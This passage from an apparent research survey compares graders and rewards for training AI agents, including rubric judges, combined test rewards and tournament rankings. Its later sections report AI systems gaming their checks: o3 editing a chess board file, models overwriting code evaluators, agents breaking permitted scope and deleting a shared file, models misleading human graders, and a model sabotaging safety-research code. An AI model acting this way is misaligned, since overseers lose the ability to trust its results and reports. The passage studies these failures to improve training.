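The researchers therefore studied disagreements separately on 100 of the problems. They took patches that passed the hidden tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric, and had GPT-5 classify the rubric's objections. It classified 54% as useful, mostly because the patch had missed the cause of the bug or ignored an important case, and the other 46% as of little use. Some of the less useful objections required one particular solution when others would have worked, which is also a fault of narrow tests. The rubric for the Matplotlib problem has both kinds of criteria.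 One requires the small chart to keep its correct position and size, which the patch failed to ensure, but others require the agent to set a particular variable in a particular function.

GPT-5 had also applied the rubrics, so its assessment of their usefulness is not independent. METR's maintainers provide better evidence that patches that pass tests often have real faults, but they did not check these rubrics.

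### What the combination adds in training

Raghavendra and colleagues used their rubrics to choose the best of 16 patches, which is easier to study than training, and did not train an agent on them. A grader that chooses patches well can still fail as a training reward. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) built two model-based graders that were almost equally good at choosing patches, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. When they used each one as the reward in training, one agent improved smoothly and the other's training collapsed.

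Choosing a patch only requires the grader to rank the best one first, whereas training uses the score of every attempt. The grader behind the collapse was worse overall at separating correct attempts from incorrect ones. It was also poorly *calibrated*, meaning its scores did not match how likely each attempt was to be correct. If a grader is well calibrated, about 90% of the attempts it scores at 0.9 are correct.

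Shum and colleagues then trained a better grader, SWE-RM, and combined it with tests. If s is SWE-RM's score, between 0 and 1, the reward is 1 + s for a patch that passes the tests, s for one that fails, and s − 0.5 if the agent does not finish. A failing patch can never outscore a passing one, but SWE-RM can still rank the attempts when all of them pass or all of them fail, where tests alone would give no signal. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of rewards for coding agents, similarly advises developers to avoid weighted sums in which a model's score can make up for failed tests.

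On SWE-bench Verified, the agent trained on the combined reward solved 54.8% of problems, compared with 51.8% for the agent trained on tests alone. The difference is only 15 problems out of 500, but the combined reward also came first on four other coding benchmarks:

| Reward in training | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
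| SWE-RM alone | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests alone | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| A poorly calibrated model | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

Training with SWE-RM alone improved the agent faster at first than training with tests did, but the agent improved less later, probably because of errors in SWE-RM's scores.

SWE-RM was trained on attempts that tests had labelled correct or incorrect, without maintainers' opinions or a rubric. It therefore contributed a finer ranking of attempts, and there is little reason to expect its scores to reflect what maintainers consider acceptable code.

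### Grading by the maintainers' own standards

FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, grades patches by maintainers' own standards. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that maintainers of 36 open-source repositories wrote the 150 tasks and their grading criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task. A patch scores zero if it fails any criterion that would lead a maintainer to reject it, and otherwise gets a weighted score.

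Ordinary programs can check some of what unit tests miss without a rubric or a reviewer, including several of the things METR's reviewers complained about. One program runs the project's own style checks, and another confirms that the patch changes only the expected files. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail if they are meaningful. A language model judges qualities that are harder to define, such as readability and sound design.

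In one task, the agent has to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest the old way. The output is identical, so no test of the output can detect the difference. But if someone later changes where the function sends its messages, only the first line of each warning will go to the new place. Under the maintainers' criteria, this is a reason to refuse the patch.

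Newer models still lose many points under these standards. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) reported scores of 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra, on larger tasks with stricter criteria than before. The scores combine correctness with quality, so they don't show how many points each model lost to faults that tests would have missed.

### Why software is an unusual case

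Programmers write tests for their own use, and a developer of training environments can collect them. Jain and colleagues assembled more than 8,100 training tasks from the history of public repositories, and had a model write tests where a project had none. They confirmed that a test was relevant by running it before and after the human fix. By contrast, bankers spent thousands of hours writing the tasks in BankerToolBench, and nobody can run a client presentation like code to see whether it works. In such fields, a model-based grader or a rubric would often have to work without the tests that combined graders rely on in software.

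The comparison also leaves out human preference. METR's maintainers accepted or rejected patches one at a time, and none of these experiments asked people to choose the better of two patches or trained an agent on their choices.

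## Do agents learn more from comparisons than from absolute scores?

Researchers working on travel planning and research reports have trained agents on choices between two attempts. A language model makes the choices because training needs far more of them than people could supply. The researchers argue that a judge gives a better training signal when it compares attempts than when it gives each one an absolute score, which is based on that attempt alone.

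### How bunched scores magnify a judge's errors

*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes the problem with absolute scores. As an agent improves, its attempts at a task become more alike, and a judge gives them nearly the same score, for example between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1. GRPO then divides by the group's small standard deviation, which turns the judge's random errors into large advantages.

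In this invented example, a judge grades four attempts from early in training and four from late. The fair score is the one the judge would give if it made no errors. In each group, the judge scores the worst attempt 0.04 too high and the best attempt 0.04 too low.

| Attempt | Early: fair score | Early: judge's score | Early: advantage | Late: fair score | Late: judge's score | Late: advantage |
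|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.20 | 0.24 | −1.32 | 0.84 | 0.88 | +1.39 |
| Third | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.51 | 0.85 | 0.85 | −0.28 |
| Second | 0.60 | 0.60 | +0.51 | 0.86 | 0.86 | +0.28 |
| Best | 0.80 | 0.76 | +1.32 | 0.87 | 0.83 | −1.39 |

Scoring errors hardly matter early in training, but late in training the same errors make GRPO reinforce the worst attempt and discourage the best. Zhang and colleagues had a judge repeatedly score one group of real attempts, and its scores for a single attempt varied about as much as its scores for different attempts. They show this for only one task.

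Judges also use few of the scores available to them, which produces ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored chatbot responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. On 7,000 pairs of responses, the separate scores tied 59.8% of the time, while direct comparisons tied 3.9% of the time. Where the scores tied but the reference labels favoured one response, direct comparison picked that response 78.5% of the time, so GPT-5 could often detect a difference that its scores did not show. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a model judging descriptions of simulated landings. Half of the pairs tied when the model scored each description separately, but only 2.7% tied when it ranked the descriptions as a group.

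Comparison did not always help. In a stricter test by Landesberg, where the task was to pick the best of four responses on a limited budget, comparing all the pairs worked less well than scoring each response separately.

### Ways to rank eight attempts

ArenaRL replaces absolute scores with a ranking. Its judge reads two attempts side by side, including the reasoning and tool calls, and scores both using a rubric. It does this twice, with the order swapped, because judges tend to favour whichever attempt is in a certain position. The attempt with the higher total wins. Zhang and colleagues tested five ways of deciding which attempts to compare, including these three:

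- Comparing every pair takes 8 × 7 / 2, or 28, comparisons for eight attempts. An attempt's score is the share of the others that it beats.
- Comparing each attempt with one anchor takes 7. The anchor is an attempt in which the agent always chose the most likely next token. This is cheap, but the other attempts never meet one another, so it is hard to order two that did about equally well against the anchor.
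- A seeded knockout takes 14. Seven comparisons with an anchor produce a rough order, and the strongest attempt then meets the weakest, as in a tennis draw. The knockout itself has 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 matches. Attempts rank by how far they get, with average scores breaking ties.

The seeding makes the two best attempts less likely to meet in the first round, where one of them would be eliminated. Doubling the group to 16 attempts raises the number of comparisons to 120 if every pair is compared, but only to 30 in the knockout.

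The software then converts each rank into a reward, with N as the number of attempts and 0 as the top rank:

r = 1 − rank / (N − 1)

The rewards are evenly spaced from 1 to 0. GRPO turns the rewards for eight attempts into advantages that run in equal steps from +1.53 to −1.53, however close the attempts are in quality.

Ranking attempts by the judge's scores does not remove the judge's errors. The worst of the late attempts in the table would still get +1.34. A tournament improves on absolute scores for these attempts only if the judge orders them more accurately when it sees them together.

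### What ArenaRL gained

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, to plan trips using tools such as map search and train timetables. The model first learned to imitate example attempts and then continued with reinforcement learning. Its result is a win rate, the share of comparisons, excluding ties, in which two model judges preferred its work to an attempt by a strong commercial model. With eight attempts per group, the designs performed as follows:

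| Design | Comparisons per group | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only, before reinforcement learning | none | 16.4% |
| One anchor | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system (attempts with equal records meet) | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination (two losses to go out), random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Every pair | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded knockout came within half a point of comparing every pair, with half the comparisons. Zhang and colleagues used it for their main experiments, which had 16 attempts per group for travel planning and eight for research reports:

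| Training | Travel planning | Research reports | Research tasks with a valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 16.4% | 16.7% | 32% |
| GRPO with absolute scores | 16.4% | 25.2% | 17% |
| ArenaRL | 41.8% | 64.3% | 99% |

The win rates for research reports count only the tasks with a valid answer, so GRPO's 25.2% comes from 17 of the 100 test tasks. The judge that gave absolute scores saw only the final answers, whereas ArenaRL's judge also saw how the agent had worked, so ArenaRL's advantage could come from this extra evidence as well as from the ranking.

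*ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same laboratory, helps to separate the effect of comparing attempts from the effect of showing the judge the agent's work. It included a method that compares every pair but shows the judge only the final answers. This method reached 32.2% on travel planning, against 16.4% for absolute scores based on the same evidence, so much of the gain did not depend on the judge seeing the agent's work. ArenaRL, which had no imitation stage in this test, reached 35.9%. In a training step with eight groups of 16 attempts, absolute scoring took 128 judge calls, comparing every pair took 960 and ArenaRL took 240.

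A comparison can also provide more than a rank. In *ArenaFlow*, the judge identifies the steps that decided each win, and training gives those steps extra credit. The judge also writes reusable strategies, which the agent receives in later attempts. This raised the win rate to 55.4% with only 248 judge calls per training step, compared with 48.6% without the step credit.

### Changing only the reward

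*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the cleanest comparison on research reports. The researchers kept the model, training data, judge and number of training steps the same, and changed only how the judge's verdicts became rewards. The agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B, searched the web and wrote a report. It made eight attempts at each question, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged them using five to seven criteria written in advance for that question.

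In the tournament, the software pairs the attempts at random, without seeding. The judge picks a winner from each pair, and each winner gets a point and advances. The software can run the whole knockout several times with new random draws and add up the points, so that one unlucky pairing matters less.

The table shows scores on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 advanced research tasks. The untrained model scored 32.13. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

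| How verdicts become rewards | Judge calls per question | After first epoch | After second epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall mark per attempt | 8 | 38.60 | 32.14 |
| A mark for each criterion, combined | 40 to 56 | 42.79 | 41.20 |
| A mark for each criterion, with GDPO | 40 to 56 | 40.61 | 50.71 |
| Every pair | 28 | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| Knockout in pairs, run three times | 21 | 52.28 | 47.81 |
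| Knockout in pairs, run four times | 28 | 46.33 | 55.04 |

After the first epoch, comparing every pair beat all the absolute methods, and the best tournament beat it by another 6 points. After the second epoch, GDPO, an absolute method, did as well as comparing every pair. GDPO is a variant of GRPO that standardises the marks for each criterion separately before combining them, so that a criterion with closely bunched marks isn't outweighed by those with a wider spread. Absolute marks can therefore work about as well as comparing every pair if the training method standardises them by criterion.

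Yang and colleagues also tested Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation. This avoids the magnification that ArenaRL describes, but it adds no information to the judge's marks. With one overall mark per attempt, Dr. GRPO scored 35.95 after the first epoch and 37.38 after the second, while ordinary GRPO fell back to the untrained model's level. This fits ArenaRL's explanation. But with a mark for each criterion, Dr. GRPO did worse than GRPO after both epochs. With either kind of mark, it scored well below the comparison methods.

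The tournament results varied widely with the settings. In some versions, the judge picked the best two of four attempts instead of the better of two:

| Times run | Pairs, first epoch | Pairs, second epoch | Fours, first epoch | Fours, second epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.40 | 50.20 | 48.79 | 53.14 |
| 2 | 51.01 | 52.96 | 49.99 | 53.64 |
| 3 | 52.28 | 47.81 | 42.60 | 46.04 |
| 4 | 46.33 | 55.04 | 49.90 | 50.32 |
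| 8 | 46.98 | 53.84 | 41.17 | 55.09 |

The best setting after the first epoch was among the worst after the second, and the setting that had been worst was now best. Yang and colleagues suggest that pairs suit early training, when attempts differ greatly in quality, and that groups of four suit later training. The results in the table don't consistently support this, and each comes from a single training run, so much of the variation may be chance.

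Choosing the best of ten settings after seeing the results also exaggerates the benefit. The ten settings average 47.1 after the first epoch and 51.8 after the second, only about 1 point higher than comparing every pair. The evidence that comparisons beat a single overall score is much stronger than the evidence for any particular tournament.

The methods trained for the same number of steps, but those using comparisons took much longer. The first epoch took an average of 11.5 hours with absolute scoring, while three knockouts took 67.8 hours and comparing every pair took 88.6. A developer with a fixed amount of time could therefore train for many more steps with absolute scores, though four of the five absolute methods improved by less than 2 points or got worse in the second epoch.

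### When every attempt wins or every attempt loses

In *QUEST*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a research agent at Ohio State University and had trouble with both kinds of grading. They first had a judge score each rubric criterion as 0 (not satisfied), 0.5 (partly satisfied) or 1 (satisfied). The total was about 1 in roughly half of cases, so it could not separate good reports from poor ones. Xie and colleagues think the judge was generous because it had nothing to compare each report with.

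They then had the judge compare each report with one by a stronger model, giving 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The agent lost nearly every time, so almost all the scores were 0. ArenaRL avoids this problem because its anchor is one of the agent's own attempts and is usually of similar quality.

The final design keeps the stronger model's report but measures how far behind the agent is. The judge reads both reports together and gives each a mark from 0 to 10 on every criterion. Weighted totals, J, then give

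score = J(agent) / (J(agent) + J(reference))

A score of 0.5 means the two reports are equally good. The software converts the score into one of five rewards:

| Score | Reward from the rubric |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 1 |
| 0.475 to just under 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.45 to just under 0.475 | 0.5 |
| 0.425 to just under 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Under 0.425 | 0 |

Suppose the reference report's total is 0.80 and the agent makes two attempts with totals of 0.72 and 0.60. Their scores are 0.474 and 0.429, so they earn rewards of 0.5 and 0.25. Under the win-or-lose rule, both would have earned 0, and the agent would have learned nothing from the difference between them.

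This method combines comparison with rubric scoring, as does ArenaRL's, where the judge also scores two attempts side by side. In both, the judge sees another piece of work before giving a mark. Xie and colleagues describe the two failures as lessons from early trials and did not train full agents with each method, so their account explains how a signal can disappear but does not measure how much the final design helped.

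The researchers also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse reports without a separate reward. It did not improve the agent, and training was unstable. They had chosen the better report in each pair by its rubric score, so the pairs were no more reliable than the scores, and a small difference in score may not have reflected a real difference in quality.

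### Checking with other judges and known answers

In Tournament-GRPO's main results, the same model judged the agent during training and evaluated it afterwards, so the agent may have learned what that model rates highly. ArenaRL has a milder form of this problem because its training judge was one of its two evaluators. However, the model and human evaluations agreed 73.9% of the time.

Yang and colleagues had a different model, Qwen3-30B, re-evaluate the agents from the end of the first epoch:

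| Training reward | Original judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| One overall mark | 38.60 | 30.45 |
| A mark for each criterion, combined | 42.79 | 24.22 |
| A mark for each criterion, with GDPO | 40.61 | 33.53 |
| Every pair | 46.25 | 35.50 |
| Knockout in pairs, run three times | 52.28 | 38.71 |
| Knockout in pairs, run four times | 46.33 | 43.06 |

Comparisons still did better with the new judge, so their advantage is unlikely to have come entirely from fitting one judge's biases. But the best tournament changed again, and combined criterion marks went from the best absolute method to the worst. The new judge belongs to the same family of models as the old one and may share its biases. On medical questions from HealthBench Professional, the differences were much smaller, with scores of 50.55 for combined criterion marks, 51.69 for comparing every pair and 52.54 for the best tournament.

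Questions with known answers avoid the problem, because a judge's taste cannot affect whether an answer is correct. In *Reasoning Arena*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), from Mistral AI and the University of Cambridge, trained a model on mathematics and science problems and tested it on mathematics, science and coding benchmarks. When a judge supplied all the rewards, the model averaged 51.6% if the judge compared every pair of attempts and 47.3% if it gave absolute scores. When they used the judge only for groups where an answer checker had passed every attempt or failed every attempt, the averages were 53.5% with comparisons and 51.3% with absolute scores.

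This is good evidence from outside ArenaRL's lab, though comparisons had a smaller advantage than in ArenaRL's own tests. The absolute scores could take only three values (0, 0.5 and 1), so a finer scale might have narrowed the gap. The tasks were also reasoning questions, with no simulated workplace.

Zhou and colleagues also tested a design that uses fewer comparisons. It compares each new attempt with the best, worst and median attempts so far, which takes at most 18 comparisons for eight attempts. A Bradley-Terry model then turns the results into scores. This design reached 53.9%, slightly more than comparing every pair.

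Comparisons can also introduce errors. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that assertive, wordy or flattering answers swayed model judges more often in comparisons than in absolute scoring, even though the judges were told to consider only whether an answer followed the request. When two answers were equally good, the judges often gave them the same absolute score but still picked a winner when comparing them. In a tournament, such a choice gives one answer a higher reward only because of its style.

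### Ranking without comparing

In all these training experiments, the judges were models, often guided by rubrics. Tournament-GRPO used the same criteria for absolute scores and comparisons, so its results concern the format of the judgement. They do not show whether human preference is a better guide than written criteria.

People could not easily replace the judge in a tournament. If each comparison took an hour, as in GDPval, a seeded knockout for one group of eight attempts would take 14 hours of expert time. Developers would instead use a reward model, which scores each attempt separately, so its scores can also bunch together.

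*GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) uses only the order of the reward model's scores. The best attempt gets an advantage of +2, the worst gets −2, and the others get evenly spaced values in between. No judge compared attempts during training. When Qwen3-8B learned to summarise posts this way, a separate model judge preferred its summaries to those of a model trained with ordinary GRPO at every stage of training compared.

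Some of the benefit of tournaments may therefore come from replacing scores with evenly spaced ranks rather than from the comparisons themselves. However, Choi and colleagues also made the advantages larger. With eight attempts, the average squared advantage is about 1.7, compared with 1 under GRPO, so the model changes more at each step, which could explain part of its faster learning.

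## What happens when an agent is trained against an imperfect grader?

Every grader described so far makes mistakes. The error rates in the earlier sections come from fixed sets of attempts, but in training the attempts change because the agent moves towards whatever the grader rewards. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of grader errors and concluded that the number of errors matters less than whether the agent can learn to cause them. Random errors don't depend on what an attempt contains, so the agent can't learn to cause more of them. But if the grader errs whenever an attempt contains a certain phrase or changes a certain file, the agent can learn to write the phrase or change the file.

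### Random errors

Suppose a grader passes 10% of bad attempts and fails 20% of good ones, at random. A bad attempt then earns 0.1 on average and a good one 0.8. The difference between them is

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate = 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7

A perfect grader has a J of 1. At a J of 0, good and bad attempts earn the same reward on average, so the agent has nothing to learn from. Below 0, training favours the bad attempts.

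Training can work even when J is low. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which gives a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% when every reward was correct. It learned nothing when they reversed half of the rewards. Llama-3.1-8B's training collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

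In theory, random grading errors slow an agent's learning without changing what it eventually learns, as long as J is above 0 and no penalty holds the model near its starting point. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python programming problems, with some test results deliberately reversed. With correct rewards, the model solved 20.8% of new problems. With a J of 0.3, it solved 16.0% when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives. Training time was limited, so the result doesn't show whether the models trained with errors would have caught up.

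*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) suggests that extra computing power does not fully make up for a grader's errors. The experiment trained two models with GRPO, added false positives and false negatives to the grading at controlled rates, and varied the number of attempts per question. Models trained with a noisy grader stayed less accurate than those trained with a reliable one however many attempts they made, and each increase in attempts helped less than the one before. False negatives lowered accuracy faster than false positives did. The models had only 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and all the questions came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so the results are weak evidence about large agents doing office work.

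The two experiments differ on which type of error does more harm, and the agent's success rate may explain why. If 20% of attempts are good, a 10% false positive rate wrongly passes 8 attempts in every 100, while a 10% false negative rate wrongly fails only 2. If 80% are good, the same rates wrongly pass 2 and wrongly fail 8. The programming model failed most problems even after training on correct rewards, so false positives affected more of its attempts. The success rate was probably higher on school mathematics. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

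In both, the false positives fell on bad attempts at random, so no particular kind of bad attempt kept earning rewards.

### Errors that an agent can find

Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic using checkers with planted faults. One checker passed any answer containing the word "python", and the model ended up solving 0.6% of problems, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. Another passed answers that opened with "Certainly", and the model stopped improving at 64.3%. A third fault worked only half the time, and the model never exploited it.

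The damage depended on how much more reward an answer earned if it contained the trigger, multiplied by how often the model produced the trigger before training. This fits GRPO, which strongly reinforces a rare success whether or not it is genuine.

A flaw in the grader can remain harmless for a long time if the agent rarely encounters it. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, loose tests raised training rewards by about 8 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged, and incorrect solutions that passed the tests did not become more common over 800 training steps. A grader's error rate before training is therefore a poor predictor of harm, because many scattered errors may do little damage while a single loophole that works reliably may ruin the training run.

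Most of this evidence comes from mathematics. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Gupta and Joshi found audits of the graders used for long agent tasks, but no training study that measured how agents respond to those graders' errors.

### Exploiting code checks

An agent can exploit a code check by submitting wrong work that the tests accept, or by interfering with whatever the tests depend on. It can also copy a fix from the project's later history, in which case the work is correct but the agent hasn't done the task itself.

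Tests loose enough to accept wrong patches are fairly common. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, an automated attacker searched for known-wrong patches that passed the tests. It found one for 18.4% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks on its first try and for 28.5% after repeated tries. On the training tasks from R2E-Gym, it succeeded at least 25% of the time.

Interfering with the check can be more damaging, because the same trick may work on every task. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment by Palisade Research in which a model had to win at chess against Stockfish, a program it could not beat. OpenAI's o3 never won a normal game but hacked the environment in 88% of its runs, while an earlier model, o1-preview, attempted a hack in 36%. One of o3's hacks was to edit the file that stored the board position, and any state check that read the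 winner from that file would have given the full reward.

The chess models were already trained, but Wu and colleagues, cited in the same review, watched the behaviour develop during training in models that could overwrite the program evaluating their code. The models' early attempts to overwrite it failed, and they went back to writing solutions. Later they tried again and succeeded, most readily when honest solutions rarely earned any reward. One model, Phi-4-mini, ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems.

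Agents can also learn to cheat from example attempts. Khalifa and colleagues first trained six models to imitate a set of attempts, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Two of eight models that skipped the imitation stage also learned to cheat, and their real performance stalled.

Barber and Denain heard from developers that robustness to reward hacking was the most important quality of an environment, and that a new grader took many rounds of correction to achieve it. They also heard that models cheated less than they had a year earlier. Recent measurements show that this varies enormously from one model to another. In December 2026, the safety-testing company Gray Swan published the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines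 rates from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* with others that appear in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
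| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Of 20 models, the seven with the lowest cheating rates came from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026). The measure covers more than tricking tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was still using. This resembles attempt B in the refund task. The rates are for finished models, so we can't use them to tell how often an agent cheats midway through training or which grader led it to cheat.

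A low rate of cheating on ordinary tasks also doesn't guarantee good behaviour under pressure. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five leading models cheated in cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). UK AISI counted an attempt as cheating if the model went outside the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule. A language model reviewed the trajectories and probably missed some cases, so the true rates may be higher. When the testers asked the models about their cheating afterwards, the models called it wrong less than half the time.

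### Exploiting the judge that applies a rubric

A language model used as a judge can be very easy to fool. Some pass an answer of a single colon. In one training run that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of a model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", because the judge tended to accept answers that opened that way. Criteria written for each task make empty answers less likely to pass but don't remove the problem.

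*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of training against an imperfect grader. The Scale AI researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical questions and 19,800 scientific ones, each with its own weighted rubric. They ran the training twice in each field, changing only the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used in their experiments with rubric rewards, and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B.

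Three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, formed a panel that marked the same answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on training. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit, and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

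If the judge newly credits criteria worth 20 points and the whole panel rejects criteria worth 13 of those points, the rate is 65%. The measure is cautious because a credit counts as wrong only if every panel member rejects it.

| Training judge | Field | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
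| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Before training, wrong acceptances made up only about 10% of the weak judge's verdicts in medicine. By the end, about two-thirds of the model's new reward was undeserved. The model made the easy genuine improvements first, and the remaining gains came increasingly from the judge's mistakes. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 points in medicine, so using a larger model did not avoid the problem.

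An outside test, HealthBench, confirmed that the answers were getting worse. The medical model trained with the weak judge scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, even though its training reward was still rising. The model trained with the strong judge kept improving until the end of training.

The researchers then sorted 53,447 wrong credits by what had gone wrong. The examples here apply their three categories to the refund email.

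- **Partial matches** made up 36.0%. A criterion requires the email to give the reason for the refund and the date when the money will arrive, and the judge credits an email that gives only the reason.
- **Unstated content** made up 34.6%. The email says "we have refunded you because of the problem you reported", and the judge fills in for itself that the lamp was broken.
- **Loose matches** made up the other 29.4%. The criterion asks for damage to the lamp, and the judge accepts a remark about a late delivery because both concern problems with the order.

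The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the share of errors in each category was nearly the same for both judges, in both fields and throughout training. The errors in the first category support BankerToolBench's rule that each criterion should test only one thing.

### Exploiting what the rubric leaves out

These rubrics would have been unsafe to train on even if the judge had applied them perfectly. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the answers of the medical model trained with the strong judge to those it gave before reinforcement learning. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when its members used the rubrics, but preferred the earlier model on 78.4% when they compared the answers without a rubric.

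On a scale from 1 to 7, the panel without a rubric rated the trained model's answers as follows, relative to the untrained model's:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The model had learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. In a sample of the rubrics, about 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, and under 9% was for being correct or for leaving something out. Training raised the share of "include" criteria that the model met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Listing what a good answer contains is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can be padded, misleading or slightly wrong.

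This casts some doubt on results where the final test is itself a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues found that dropping the negative criteria made no difference to a model's HealthBench score. But HealthBench may not detect the harm, because about three-quarters of its weight is also for including things.

The judge's quality still mattered. In medicine, the strong judge cut the loss in overall quality by more than half, and in science it left only a small loss, though the untrained model still won most of the comparisons.

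The study is limited because every judge was a language model, the researchers ran each version only once, and the link between "include" criteria and worse answers is a correlation. The model also only answered questions, without tools, files or a database. An agent has more ways to raise its score, since it can change the records that its judge reads. But an agent writing a report or an email is probably no less likely to pad it.

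### Exploiting human preference

Researchers first studied the same pattern in reward models trained on human preferences, where they call it *over-optimisation*. The reward model's score keeps rising while quality, as people would judge it, starts to fall.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, work out which errors are responsible. They assume the usual training objective, which raises the reward but penalises the model for drifting from its starting point. The ideal result gives each answer a probability proportional to

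starting probability × exp(r / β)

where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, an answer with a reward of 1.0 gains about 148 times as much probability as an equally likely one with a reward of 0.5. Training therefore shifts nearly all the probability to the few answers with the highest rewards, and the order of the rest hardly matters.

In their calculations, if the reward model ranks only the best 10% of answers correctly and misjudges the rest, training still soon comes close to the best possible result. If it misjudges the best answers, the model being trained seems to improve at first, then collapses as it moves further from its starting point. This would explain why over-optimisation tends to appear late, and why a test on average attempts can miss it. A reward model learns mostly from average attempts, because a model still in training seldom produces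 excellent ones.

Models can also learn to mislead human graders. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), participants had three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. Ordinary training on human feedback made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. Participants accepted wrong answers more often than before, by about 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 on programming problems. The model learned this without being deliberately trained to deceive, because convincing wrong answers received higher rewards than unconvincing ones.

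Those models are now old, and the participants had little time. An expert who spends an hour on a comparison should be harder to mislead, but later work with model judges suggests that models can learn to fool more careful graders too. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, models trained against judges that reason before deciding learned to write text that fooled both those judges and a stronger judge used to check the models. On a test of creative writing, this text won 89.6% of its comparisons.

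### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

Training against an imperfect grader can also lead to misbehavior outside the graded task. In a study published in November 2025, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Anthropic researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on real coding environments where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. At about the same point in training, it began to misbehave on tests unrelated to coding scores. It reasoned about hiding its aims and cooperated with fictional criminals. When the researchers had it work on code for their own safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts.

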